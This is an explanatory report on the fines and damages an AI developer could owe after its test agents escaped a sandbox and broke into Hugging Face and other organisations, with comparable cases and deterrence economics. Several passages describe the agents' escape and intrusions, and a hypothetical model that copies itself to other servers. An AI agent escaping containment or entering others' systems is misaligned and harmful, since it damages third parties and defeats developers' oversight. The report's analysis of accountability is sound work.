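The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that promised secure testing and then ran careless tests might well violate this ban. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can seek a fine only if the company then disobeys an order to stop. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day of disobedience can count as another violation.

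The reason is that "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad terms. Congress left the FTC to work out what they mean in particular industries, and it would be harsh to fine a company for breaking a rule that nobody had spelled out. An order sets out exactly what the company must do. The FTC could fine Facebook in 2019, for instance, because the company had broken a 2012 order.

There are two main exceptions for first offenders, and each depends on what the company knew:

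- The FTC can seek a fine if a company breaks one of its specific rules, such as the one on children's online privacy, and knew or can fairly be taken to have known that its conduct was prohibited.
- It can also seek one if a company engages in a practice that the FTC has already condemned in a contested case against somebody else, provided the company actually knew that the practice was unlawful. The FTC sometimes sends companies formal notices of such decisions so that they cannot plead ignorance.

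Neither exception fits careless containment well, because the FTC has no specific rule about keeping AI agents inside a sandbox. Courts used to order first offenders to pay back money they had gained, which was a partial substitute, but the Supreme Court ended the most convenient version of this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A federal case about the July attack would therefore be more likely to end in an order governing OpenAI's future tests, and breaking that order could be expensive.

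### Shares of turnover under the GDPR

European law ties maximum fines more directly to a company's size. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets two maximum fines in Article 83. For failures such as inadequate data security, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the law's basic principles or of people's rights over their data, it is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher.

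The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the models behind them, uses the same method. The next table applies only the percentages to OpenAI's reported revenue of $13.1 billion, because the fixed sums do not matter for a company of that size.

| Type of violation | Share of turnover | Maximum for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: inadequate security or failure to report a data breach | 2% | $262 million |
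| AI Act: breach of the rules for general-purpose models | 3% | $393 million |
| GDPR: breach of basic principles or individual rights | 4% | $524 million |
| AI Act: use of a prohibited practice | 7% | $917 million |

Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted guidelines in 2023 that break the calculation into five steps:

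1. The regulator identifies the conduct and decides whether it amounts to one infringement or several.
2. It chooses a starting amount based on the type of infringement, its seriousness and the company's turnover.
3. It adjusts that amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, such as earlier infringements or efforts to limit the damage.
4. It checks that the result does not exceed the legal maximum.
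5. It considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and changes it if necessary.

Fault matters mainly at the second step, where the regulator considers whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. The guidelines treat intent as making an infringement more serious, and negligence as neutral at best. The starting amount for the fine is up to 10% of the legal maximum for an infringement of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium, and 20% to 100% for high.

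Suppose one of OpenAI's agents escaped because of poor security and copied Europeans' personal data, and the 2% maximum of $262 million applied. If the regulator judged the infringement to be of medium seriousness, the starting amount would be between $26 million and $52 million. If it judged the negligence bad enough to make the infringement highly serious, the starting amount could be anywhere from $52 million to $262 million. Gross negligence could therefore cost the company several times as much as an ordinary mistake, even though the GDPR has no category by that name.

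In this example, OpenAI would have to be responsible for the data under the GDPR, but it is unclear whether the law treats a developer as responsible for data that its agent took without anyone asking it to. An agent that stole only software, or wiped a database containing nothing about identifiable people, would not break the GDPR.

### The Deutsche Wohnen ruling

Regulators disagreed for several years about whether they had to prove fault before imposing a GDPR fine. The test case involved Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord that had kept tenants' personal data without properly checking whether it still needed them. Berlin's privacy regulator fined the company about €14.5 million in 2019. German law made it difficult to fine a company without identifying a responsible manager, so a Berlin court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR required regulators to identify one, and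 whether an infringement was enough for a fine without proof of fault.

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a regulator can fine a company only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not actually realise this. The regulator does not have to identify a responsible individual or show that management knew what was happening.

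California's rule on punitive damages is nearly the opposite, because the victim must trace malice to an officer, director or managing agent. A developer whose engineers knew about a weakness but didn't tell the executives might avoid punitive damages in California, but the executives' ignorance would not protect it from a GDPR fine. The Court also confirmed that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a developer can't reduce it by running its tests through a small subsidiary.

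### The AI Act's fines

Article 99 of the AI Act covers companies that sell or use AI systems, and national authorities enforce it. It allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, 3% for most other breaches and 1% for giving authorities incorrect information. The limit is the higher of the percentage and a fixed sum, or the lower of the two for small companies. The authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent.

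These penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, but an authority can impose one only if the underlying duty is in force. The prohibitions are already in force. The EU has moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

Article 101 is more relevant to companies like OpenAI. It allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules on these models, or for intentionally or negligently obstructing the Commission by withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a demand to reduce a risk. A fine in 2026 would be based on 2025 turnover, so OpenAI's ceiling would be the $393 million in the table. The ceiling will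 be higher in 2027 if its revenue grew in 2026.

The timing was fortunate for OpenAI because the Commission could not impose fines under these rules until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers have had duties under the rules since August 2025.

The AI Act might not fully cover a similar attack today. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against security threats and report serious incidents, but it generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law did not cover the experimental model behind most of the July activity. The Commission could answer that OpenAI's carelessness about testing also affected the models it did sell. OpenAI has asked California to close the same gap in SB 53.

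### What happened to Italy's fine on OpenAI

The best-known European fine against an AI developer did not last. In December 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. It found that the company had used personal data for training without an adequate legal basis, had not told people enough about this, had not reported a March 2023 data breach to the regulator and had not checked users' ages properly. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

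OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period. It appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. A maximum fine is therefore a poor guide to what a developer will eventually pay, because regulators must first establish a violation that survives an appeal. In Italy, that process took more than three years from the original data breach.

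OpenAI's €15 million fine was large compared with its revenue in Italy, as the company complained, but very small compared with its worldwide turnover, which was in the billions. The GDPR bases the maximum fine on worldwide turnover, so OpenAI's Italian revenue did not limit how much it could be fined.

### When a fine is too large

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a penalty is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt, but the government wanted to keep all of it. The Court ruled that this would be grossly disproportional. In 2019 it confirmed that the limit also binds the states. The Court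 has never decided whether the clause protects companies, but Californian courts have applied it to them.

The California Supreme Court set out four factors in a 2005 case about a tobacco company that had given away cigarettes at public events:

- how culpable the defendant was
- how the penalty compares with the harm
- what penalties similar statutes impose
- whether the defendant can pay.

Gross negligence would count under the first of these factors, because greater fault makes a large total easier to justify. The Court of Appeal used the same factors to uphold the $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson. The companies had misled people for years about a permanent implant, and the trial judge's original, larger penalty was less than half of 1% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth of about $70 billion.

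The constitutional limits are most useful to a defendant when small penalties add up to a large one. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a landlord cut off the utilities at a tenant's mobile home. The statute imposed a mandatory penalty of $100 a day, and after 173 days the landlord owed $17,300. The California Supreme Court ruled that the total was unconstitutional in the circumstances, although $100 would not be excessive for a single day.

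OpenAI could make a similar argument if a court counted all 17,000 log events and fined the two defendants $85 million. If Hugging Face's costs were $4 million, the invented figure used earlier, the penalty would be about 21 times the harm. OpenAI could also point to SB 53, where the legislature recently decided that $1 million was enough for a serious violation by a large AI developer. The state would reply that OpenAI had ignored repeated warnings, that the attack could have done far more damage and that $85 million was less than three days of the company's revenue. The revenue argument is stronger here than in a punitive damages claim, because ability to pay is one of the four factors, whereas wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional punitive award.

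The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids penalties that are disproportionate to the offence. But the GDPR and the AI Act both require penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so a fine can also be unlawfully small. Ireland's privacy regulator, for example, planned to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to explain how it used people's data. Other regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board told the Irish regulator to impose a higher fine. It fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, and WhatsApp challenged the fine in court.

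The Excessive Fines Clause sets no equivalent minimum. If a Californian court counted only the five organisations that OpenAI's agents entered in July and fined each defendant $12,500, the Constitution would not require a larger fine. A European regulator that proposed the same fine would have to explain how that amount could deter a company with $13.1 billion in revenue.

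## Sums paid in comparable negligence cases

No court has yet decided what a developer owes for an escaped AI agent, so the best guide is what companies have paid for other serious failures of care. Those sums vary enormously, partly because some companies were more at fault than others. They also depend heavily on whether the law sets an amount for each unit of harm, such as a barrel of spilled oil or a pirated book.

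### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, killing 11 workers. Oil then poured into the sea for nearly three months.

The Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, makes an operator pay a civil penalty for each barrel it spills. At the time of BP's spill the usual maximum was $1,100 a barrel, which applied even to a careful operator. For gross negligence or wilful misconduct the maximum was $4,300. The federal judge Barbier (2014), in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Phase One Trial*, held that the higher rate applied. His court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015), then put the spill at 3.19 million barrels for penalty purposes:

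- Without gross negligence: 3.19 million × $1,100 = about $3.5 billion
- With gross negligence: 3.19 million × $4,300 = about $13.7 billion

The finding on fault therefore raised BP's maximum penalty by about $10.2 billion. The maximum also depended on the barrel count. *Judge: BP Acted with “Gross Negligence” in Gulf Oil Spill* (Breslow, 2014) had reported a possible penalty of up to $18 billion, which would require about 4.2 million barrels at the higher rate.

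Barbier had two grounds for his finding, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) restated when BP asked it to reconsider. One was a single decision by BP's representative on the rig to accept a negative pressure test as a success, although the readings suggested a leak. The crew ran this test before leaving the well, lowering the pressure inside to see whether oil or gas leaked in. Lewis Brisbois' *BP Bears Brunt of Liability for Macondo Spill and Accompanying Statutory Liability* explains that the representative did not order another test even after a BP engineer on shore had interpreted the result as a failure. Barbier called this an "extreme departure from the care required under the circumstances", and stressed that greater danger calls for greater care.

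The other ground was a series of lesser mistakes that together amounted to gross negligence. For example, BP skipped a critical test of the cement, and Canadian Consulting Engineer reported that Barbier attributed this decision to a wish to save time and money.

BP argued that it should be liable only for conduct it had authorised or later approved. Barbier disagreed, holding that the Clean Water Act makes a company liable for its employees' gross negligence. He also thought BP's conduct was bad enough for punitive damages, but the case law of his region's appeal court ruled them out. According to JD Supra, he made a point of adding that he would have awarded them under the law of two other regions. An employee's mistake could therefore add billions to a company's civil penalty without exposing it to punitive damages. If a similar statute covered AI agents, California could rely on what OpenAI's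 on-call staff did in June without showing that any of them set company policy.

In 2015 BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty. The penalty came to about $1,724 a barrel, or 40% of the maximum for gross negligence. It was still about $2 billion more than BP could have owed at the lower rate, which applies when there is no gross negligence.

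The settlement contains no formula for the $5.5 billion, but there were good reasons for a discount. The Act requires judges to consider other penalties for the same incident and the operator's efforts to limit the damage, as well as its fault. BP had already agreed to pay about $4 billion in a criminal case and had spent more than $14 billion on the clean-up. It was also appealing against the finding of gross negligence, and the higher rate would not have applied if it had won. Most of the other $15.3 billion went towards restoring the coast and compensating the states for economic losses, which the governments may have preferred to a larger fine.

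OpenAI's restart on 7 July resembles BP's decision to carry on after a doubtful test, since somebody in each company had information that should have stopped the work. But BP's test was designed to check whether the well was sealed, while OpenAI's alerts were only a sign that its sandbox might fail again. The larger difference is that penalties for an oil spill can be set per barrel, and there is no equivalent unit for escaped agents. The maximum penalty in California's lawsuit could be $12,500 or $42.5 million per defendant, depending on what the court counts.

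### Unheeded warnings at Knight Capital and Equifax

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, is closer to the AI cases because its software acted faster than its staff could follow. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading code, which an engineer had failed to copy to one of eight servers. Old code on that server then sent unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

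Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails identifying an error. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so employees generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC still treated the emails as a missed opportunity to prevent the loss.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what it had lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to Investment Executive, Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC had charged it with breaking a rule that requires trading firms to have adequate safeguards, so nobody had to decide whether leaving 97 emails unread was gross negligence.

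Knight had little need of a large penalty to make it take more care, because its carelessness had already lost it $460 million of its own money. An AI developer whose agent does $460 million of damage to strangers, by contrast, loses nothing directly until somebody makes it pay.

A data breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company, exposed the personal data of about 147 million people. Equifax had received a warning in March 2017 about a critical flaw in its software. According to US Federal Trade Commission allegations quoted by VentureBeat, its security team ordered staff to fix every vulnerable system within 48 hours, but the company did not check that they had done so. Hackers used the flaw to get in. KQED reported that Equifax did not discover the unrepaired database until four months after the warning, when it noticed suspicious traffic.

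In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million and potentially up to $700 million, the FTC announced. The minimum consisted of:

- $300 million for a consumer fund, which could grow to $425 million if claims required it
- $175 million for the states
- $100 million in civil penalties to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency.

The FTC generally cannot fine a first offender, so Equifax's federal penalty went to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. At least one prominent Democrat thought the FTC had been too lenient, according to Next TV's *Equifax Settles FTC, States' Breach Investigation*. If divided equally among the victims, the consumer fund would provide between $2 and $3 each. The civil penalty comes to 68 cents per victim.

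In guidance based on the case, the FTC described repairing known flaws, dividing a network into segments and monitoring for intruders as basic security. OpenAI's failure to use its existing monitor on its most dangerous tests looks similar to Equifax's failure to check its repairs. But Equifax was itself the victim of a crime. It paid for its weak security, while the hackers, whom US prosecutors later identified as members of the Chinese military, paid nothing. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face had the weak defences and OpenAI had released the attackers. OpenAI is also easy to identify and has plenty of money, so a victim would have much less reason to blame only the defences.

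### Cruise's crash and its reports

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise settled with her privately. Press reports in 2024 put the sum between $8 million and $12 million. None of the fines that followed was for injuring her. All of them concerned what Cruise told regulators:

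| Authority | Payment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million | Reports that left out the dragging |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false record intended to influence the investigation |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Allegations of a cover-up |

The US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the criminal case. The morning after the crash, Cruise staff tried to show regulators a video of it, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. They sent a copy that day. Their written report still left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct it in another report ten days after the crash. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years if Cruise paid, cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme. *Cruise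 fined $500K for submitting a false report* covers the highway safety agency's earlier fine, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* covers California's.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, roughly a fifth of the reported settlement. Fortune (2024) reported that California's regulator could have fined Cruise up to $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. The final figure was much closer to Cruise's offer. Fortune also described much heavier consequences: California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, senior managers left, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff.

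The Cruise case shows that an honest report can matter more to a regulator than proof of negligence, which nobody had to establish. OpenAI faces less risk on this point because it informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. OpenAI also needed no permit to run ExploitGym, whereas California could take Cruise's cars off the road by suspending a permit.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

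Delta Air Lines' case against CrowdStrike tests whether a software contract's limit on liability still applies when the supplier is grossly negligent. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent customers a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows devices. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and claims $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, though Gizmodo pointed out that the cancellations also saved it $50 million in fuel.

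CrowdStrike says its contract caps damages at single-digit millions of dollars. TechTarget's *What the Delta-CrowdStrike lawsuit may mean for IT contracts* quotes Delta's reply that the contract "does not cap liability or damages for gross negligence or willful misconduct". If the cap were $5 million, for example, a finding of gross negligence could raise Delta's compensation 100-fold, to $500 million.

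Georgia law, which governs the claim, treats gross negligence as a failure to use even slight diligence. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that this was enough for the claim to continue, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her warning that she was applying "indulgent standards". At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

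Ellerbe also let Delta's computer trespass claim proceed, because Delta said it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. That claim would be harder to bring against OpenAI, which did not intend its agents to reach anyone else's computers.

Press accounts of the ruling differ sharply. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised that the judge had dismissed Delta's fraud claims and was unconvinced by its general arguments against the economic loss rule. Both accounts can be right, because Delta kept the claims that might defeat the cap but has not yet shown that they will.

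The case has not reached trial. CrowdStrike reported in its filing for the quarter ending in April 2026 that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. Passengers have lost a separate lawsuit against the company. The trial court held that a federal law on airline services overrode their claims, and an appeals court agreed on 20 May 2026.

So far, the outage has apparently cost CrowdStrike far more in legal and other expenses than in settlements. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* records $60.1 million of costs from the outage in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next, after allowing for insurance. The company described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expected insurance to cover them.

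The contract also makes Delta's case a poor guide to the July intrusion. Delta has to overcome the contract's cap because it was a customer, but Hugging Face faces no such cap. Delta's case is much more relevant to a business that hires an AI agent and is harmed by its mistakes.

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

By far the largest sum that an AI developer has agreed to pay in these cases is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic accepted in 2025 to settle a copyright claim, not a negligence claim. Authors had sued the company for downloading pirated books to train Claude. Before the settlement, Judge William Alsup had ruled that AI companies could train on legally purchased books but not pirated ones, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains.

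Copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages, a sum within a range set by statute, without proving any loss. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was breaking the law, and as much as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works. Statutory damages for all of them would have ranged from an ordinary minimum of about $362 million to a maximum of about $72 billion for wilful infringement. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per work, which is four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum. No jury decided whether it had acted wilfully. The judge noted that the authors had a strong case on the downloading but might have lost at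 trial.

Authors have filed claims for 91.3% of the listed works, an unusually high share. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that each claimed work should receive about $3,127, after the judge cut the lawyers' fees from a requested $187.5 million to about $101.5 million. It also reports three appeals by early September, which could delay the payments.

The payment per pirated book is therefore over 1,000 times the payment per stolen Equifax record, though losing control of one's financial identity is at least as serious as losing the sale of a book. The book authors had a statutory minimum to rely on, which Equifax's victims lacked. A fixed sum per victim works best when one act harms a great many people slightly, and it would do little for the companies harmed in July. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of five outside organisations, so $3,000 each would come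 to $15,000, and even the copyright maximum of $150,000 each would come to only $750,000.

### The cases side by side

The table includes the Exxon and Tesla punitive awards for comparison. Where nobody has measured the loss, the table uses the compensation instead. In 2018, BP estimated its total bill at about $65 billion, or roughly $55 billion without penalties. The revenue figures come from the companies' accounts for the last full year before the settlement or award, except for Knight's, which is for 2011, before its trading loss, and Anthropic's, which is its annualised revenue of just over $5 billion in August 2025.

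| Case | Fault | Harm | Compensation | Penalty or punitive damages | Share of loss | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | Gross negligence found | 11 deaths, 3.19 million barrels | About $55 billion, including clean-up | $5.5 billion civil penalty | 10% | 1.6% |
| Knight Capital | Inadequate controls alleged | $460 million, Knight's own loss | None | $12 million | 2.6% | 0.9% |
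| Cruise | False reporting admitted | One serious injury | $8–12 million, reported | $2.1 million | 18–26% | 2% |
| Equifax | Weak security alleged | 147 million people's data | $300–425 million fund | $100 million, plus $175 million to states | 24–33%, without the states' share | 2.9%, without the states' share |
| Delta v. CrowdStrike | Gross negligence alleged | About $500 million claimed | None yet | None yet | – | – |
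| Anthropic copyright | Piracy alleged | 482,460 books copied | $1.5 billion | None | – | Nearly 30%, all compensation |
| *Exxon Valdez* | Recklessness found | 11 million gallons spilled | $507.5 million | $507.5 million | 100% | 0.1% |
| Tesla Autopilot, on appeal | Fault sufficient for punitive damages found | One death, one serious injury | $129 million, of which Tesla owes $42.6 million | $200 million | 155% | 0.2% |

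Eight cases are too few for statistics, and settlements hide much of the reasoning behind them. Still, some explanations fit better than others.

**Harm** explains the rough order of the penalties. BP caused by far the largest loss and paid by far the largest penalty, while Cruise, which injured one person, paid the smallest. But harm doesn't predict the exact amount well, since the penalties range from under 3% of the loss to more than 150%. A death or serious injury can also lead to a larger award than a purely financial loss that is many times greater. The Tesla jury awarded nearly 17 times Knight's penalty in punitive damages alone.

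Fault clearly affects the sum paid when a law ties money to it. BP's penalty was legally possible only because of the finding of gross negligence, and the two highest shares of loss in the table are punitive awards, which require serious fault. Without such a law, the effect of fault is much harder to see in the figures. Knight ignored 97 emails, and Equifax failed to check that staff had carried out an urgent security order. A California jury might have called either failure an extreme departure from ordinary care, but nobody had to decide whether it was, and both companies' penalties were comparatively modest.

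The number of victims has little effect on the sum paid on its own. Equifax's victims outnumbered Anthropic's pirated books by about 300 to one, but Equifax's consumer fund was less than a third as large as Anthropic's settlement. The sum seems to depend on whether the law multiplies a fixed amount by the number of victims, books or barrels.

**Concealment** reliably leads to fines because a regulator can prove a false statement more easily than careless engineering. The amount depends heavily on who was misled. Cruise paid $2.1 million for misleading reports to regulators. In 2012, BP paid the SEC another $525 million for understating to investors how fast the oil was flowing, more than 40 times what Knight paid for the failure that nearly destroyed it.

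For the invented $4 million loss at Hugging Face, the lowest and highest shares in the table would give a penalty of between about $104,000 and $6.2 million. OpenAI took in the lower amount about every four minutes in 2025, and the higher amount about every four hours. If an agent did $1 billion of damage to a hospital network, the same shares would give a penalty of between $26 million and $1.55 billion. The higher figure is about 12% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

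## How large a penalty must be to deter

Revenue alone does not determine whether a fine deters, even when the fine equals only four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A company deciding whether to take a precaution compares what it would save by skipping it with what it might have to pay. A modest fine can be enough if the precaution is cheap and regulators catch most offenders. Even a billion-dollar fine may not deter a company that would fall behind a competitor by taking the precaution, or one that doesn't have a billion dollars.

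### The fine and the gain

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will take a precaution when

p × F > G

Here F is the fine, p is the chance that skipping the precaution leads to the fine, and G is what the company gains by skipping the precaution.

For weak containment, p is small because several things must happen before a developer pays a fine. Suppose a developer that leaves its monitor off has a 20% chance of a harmful escape, investigators have a 50% chance of tracing the agent to the developer, and a regulator that sues has a 50% chance of winning. The product, p, is 5%. If the monitor costs $500,000 to run and would prevent any escape, the fine must exceed $10 million. If the monitor would only halve the chance of an escape, the fine must exceed $20 million, because the developer could still be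 fined with the monitor on.

Becker pointed out that a government can make up for a low chance of punishment with a high fine. This saves public money, since investigators are expensive and a larger fine costs little more to impose than a smaller one. It stops working once the fine reaches the legal maximum or exceeds what the company can pay.

A fine just large enough to cancel the gain deters sensible omissions as well as careless ones. The isolated network in the earlier example of Hand's formula cost $400,000 and prevented only $20,000 of expected losses, so a fine should not force developers to buy it. Becker therefore related the ideal fine to the harm an offence does. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will make Hand's comparison itself and buy the monitor but not the isolated network.

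### Multiplying damages for harm that escapes liability

Ordinary compensation makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes only if every victim sues and wins. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell worked out the correction in *Punitive Damages* (1998). If H is the harm and p is now the chance of liability once the harm has happened, total damages should be

H ÷ p

With the figures above, that chance is 50% × 50%, or 25%. The developer should therefore pay $40 million for a $10 million harm: $10 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages. A developer that causes four such harms will pay once on average, and the $40 million will equal the total damage.

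The table applies the formula to a $10 million harm.

| Chance of liability | Total damages | Punitive damages to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million | 1 to 1 |
| 34% | $30 million | 2 to 1 |
| 25% | $40 million | 3 to 1 |
| 11% | $89 million | 8 to 1 |
| 1% | $1 billion | 99 to 1 |

The constitutional limit on punitive damages, roughly nine times compensatory damages, allows the full multiplier unless developers escape liability more than nine times in ten. The one-to-one limit from *Exxon* allows it only if they escape no more than half the time.

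The 34% row uses California's allegation that OpenAI had made public only 27 of more than 80 losses of control. This is a very rough stand-in for p, because a disclosed incident may not lead to liability. The intrusion at Hugging Face is public, but the company doesn't want to sue and might not recover much if it did. Many of the other incidents may have harmed no outsider, so there would be no damages to multiply. If victims won damages in one in three public incidents, the chance of liability would fall to 11% and the damages on a $10 million harm would rise to $89 million.

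Gross negligence is not a factor in this formula. Polinsky and Shavell argued that Exxon should have paid no punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because 11 million gallons of oil were certain to be noticed and traced to the company. By the same reasoning, a grossly negligent developer whose agent publicly shuts down a hospital should pay only compensation, while a careless one whose agent secretly copies files should pay several times the loss. Many people would find that unjust, and punitive damages exist partly to express condemnation. The economic argument does support extra damages for one kind of bad conduct, concealment, because a developer that deletes its logs is less likely to be held liable.

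### What containment costs compared with the fines

OpenAI has not published the cost of its safeguards, so any application to an AI developer needs some invented figures. Delay is the easiest cost to estimate. OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion comes to about $252 million a week. Delaying a new model does not stop sales of the old ones, so suppose the new model would add 10% to revenue. Each week of delay then costs about $25 million, and three weeks cost about $75 million.

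The next table keeps p at 5% and assumes, generously to the fines, that each precaution would remove the risk completely.

| Precaution | Gain from skipping it | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Running an existing monitor | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Much stronger isolation | $10 million | $200 million |
| Delaying a release for three weeks | $75 million | $1.5 billion |

A $1 million fine under California's SB 53 would deter none of these omissions. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, the maximum would be $85 million for both defendants if a court counted every event in Hugging Face's attack log, which would be enough to deter omitting the monitor. If the court instead counted the five organisations the agents entered, the maximum would be $25,000, which would be too little. The EU's maximum of $393 million for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models would deter omitting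 both the monitor and the isolation. None of these fines would make a three-week delay worthwhile, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

Having to compensate victims also deters developers. If an escape could do $1 billion of damage to a hospital network, a 5% chance of paying for it costs the developer $50 million on average. That is enough to justify the monitor and the isolation without any fine. Fines therefore matter most when the law undercompensates victims, or when an agent could have done severe damage but happened not to.

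### What a race does to the gain

The $75 million estimate assumes that customers wait. Some might go to a competitor that released its model first and not come back. If a delay cost OpenAI 1% of its revenue for three years, the loss would be $393 million, equal to the EU's maximum fine. At a p of 5%, the fine would have to be nearly $7.9 billion to deter the company from rushing.

Competition sometimes encourages safety, as Trout discusses in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews economic research on accidents. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous may buy something else, so its seller has a reason to take care even without lawsuits. That pressure is much weaker when the victims are strangers. Trout gives the hypothetical example of a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Something similar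 happened to Hugging Face in 2026, and OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave over it because their own accounts were not the target.

The same competition can make enforcement easier if the rules are enforced against every developer. When all of them have to wait three weeks, none loses customers to the others, and the gain from skipping the wait falls back towards $75 million or less. A credible threat to fine any developer that skips the wait therefore removes much of the reason to rush, whereas fining only one leaves that developer worried about its rivals. But developers must also believe that foreign competitors will wait.

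Developers may also misjudge p. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that the developers that most underestimate the risks are likely to be the most successful, because they spend less on caution and move faster. A developer that puts the chance of a harmful escape at 2% when it is really 20% will treat any fine for an escape as a tenth of its actual size.

### When a company cannot pay

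Shavell described a more basic problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which is that a company cannot lose more than it has. If a start-up with $50 million in assets runs an agent with a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up expects to pay only 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Multiplying the damages by four would not help, because the start-up could not pay even the original billion.

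Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what a claim against such a company may be worth. The chatbot developer filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after settling several families' lawsuits in January. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributed the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits contributed, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that by the company's own account its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

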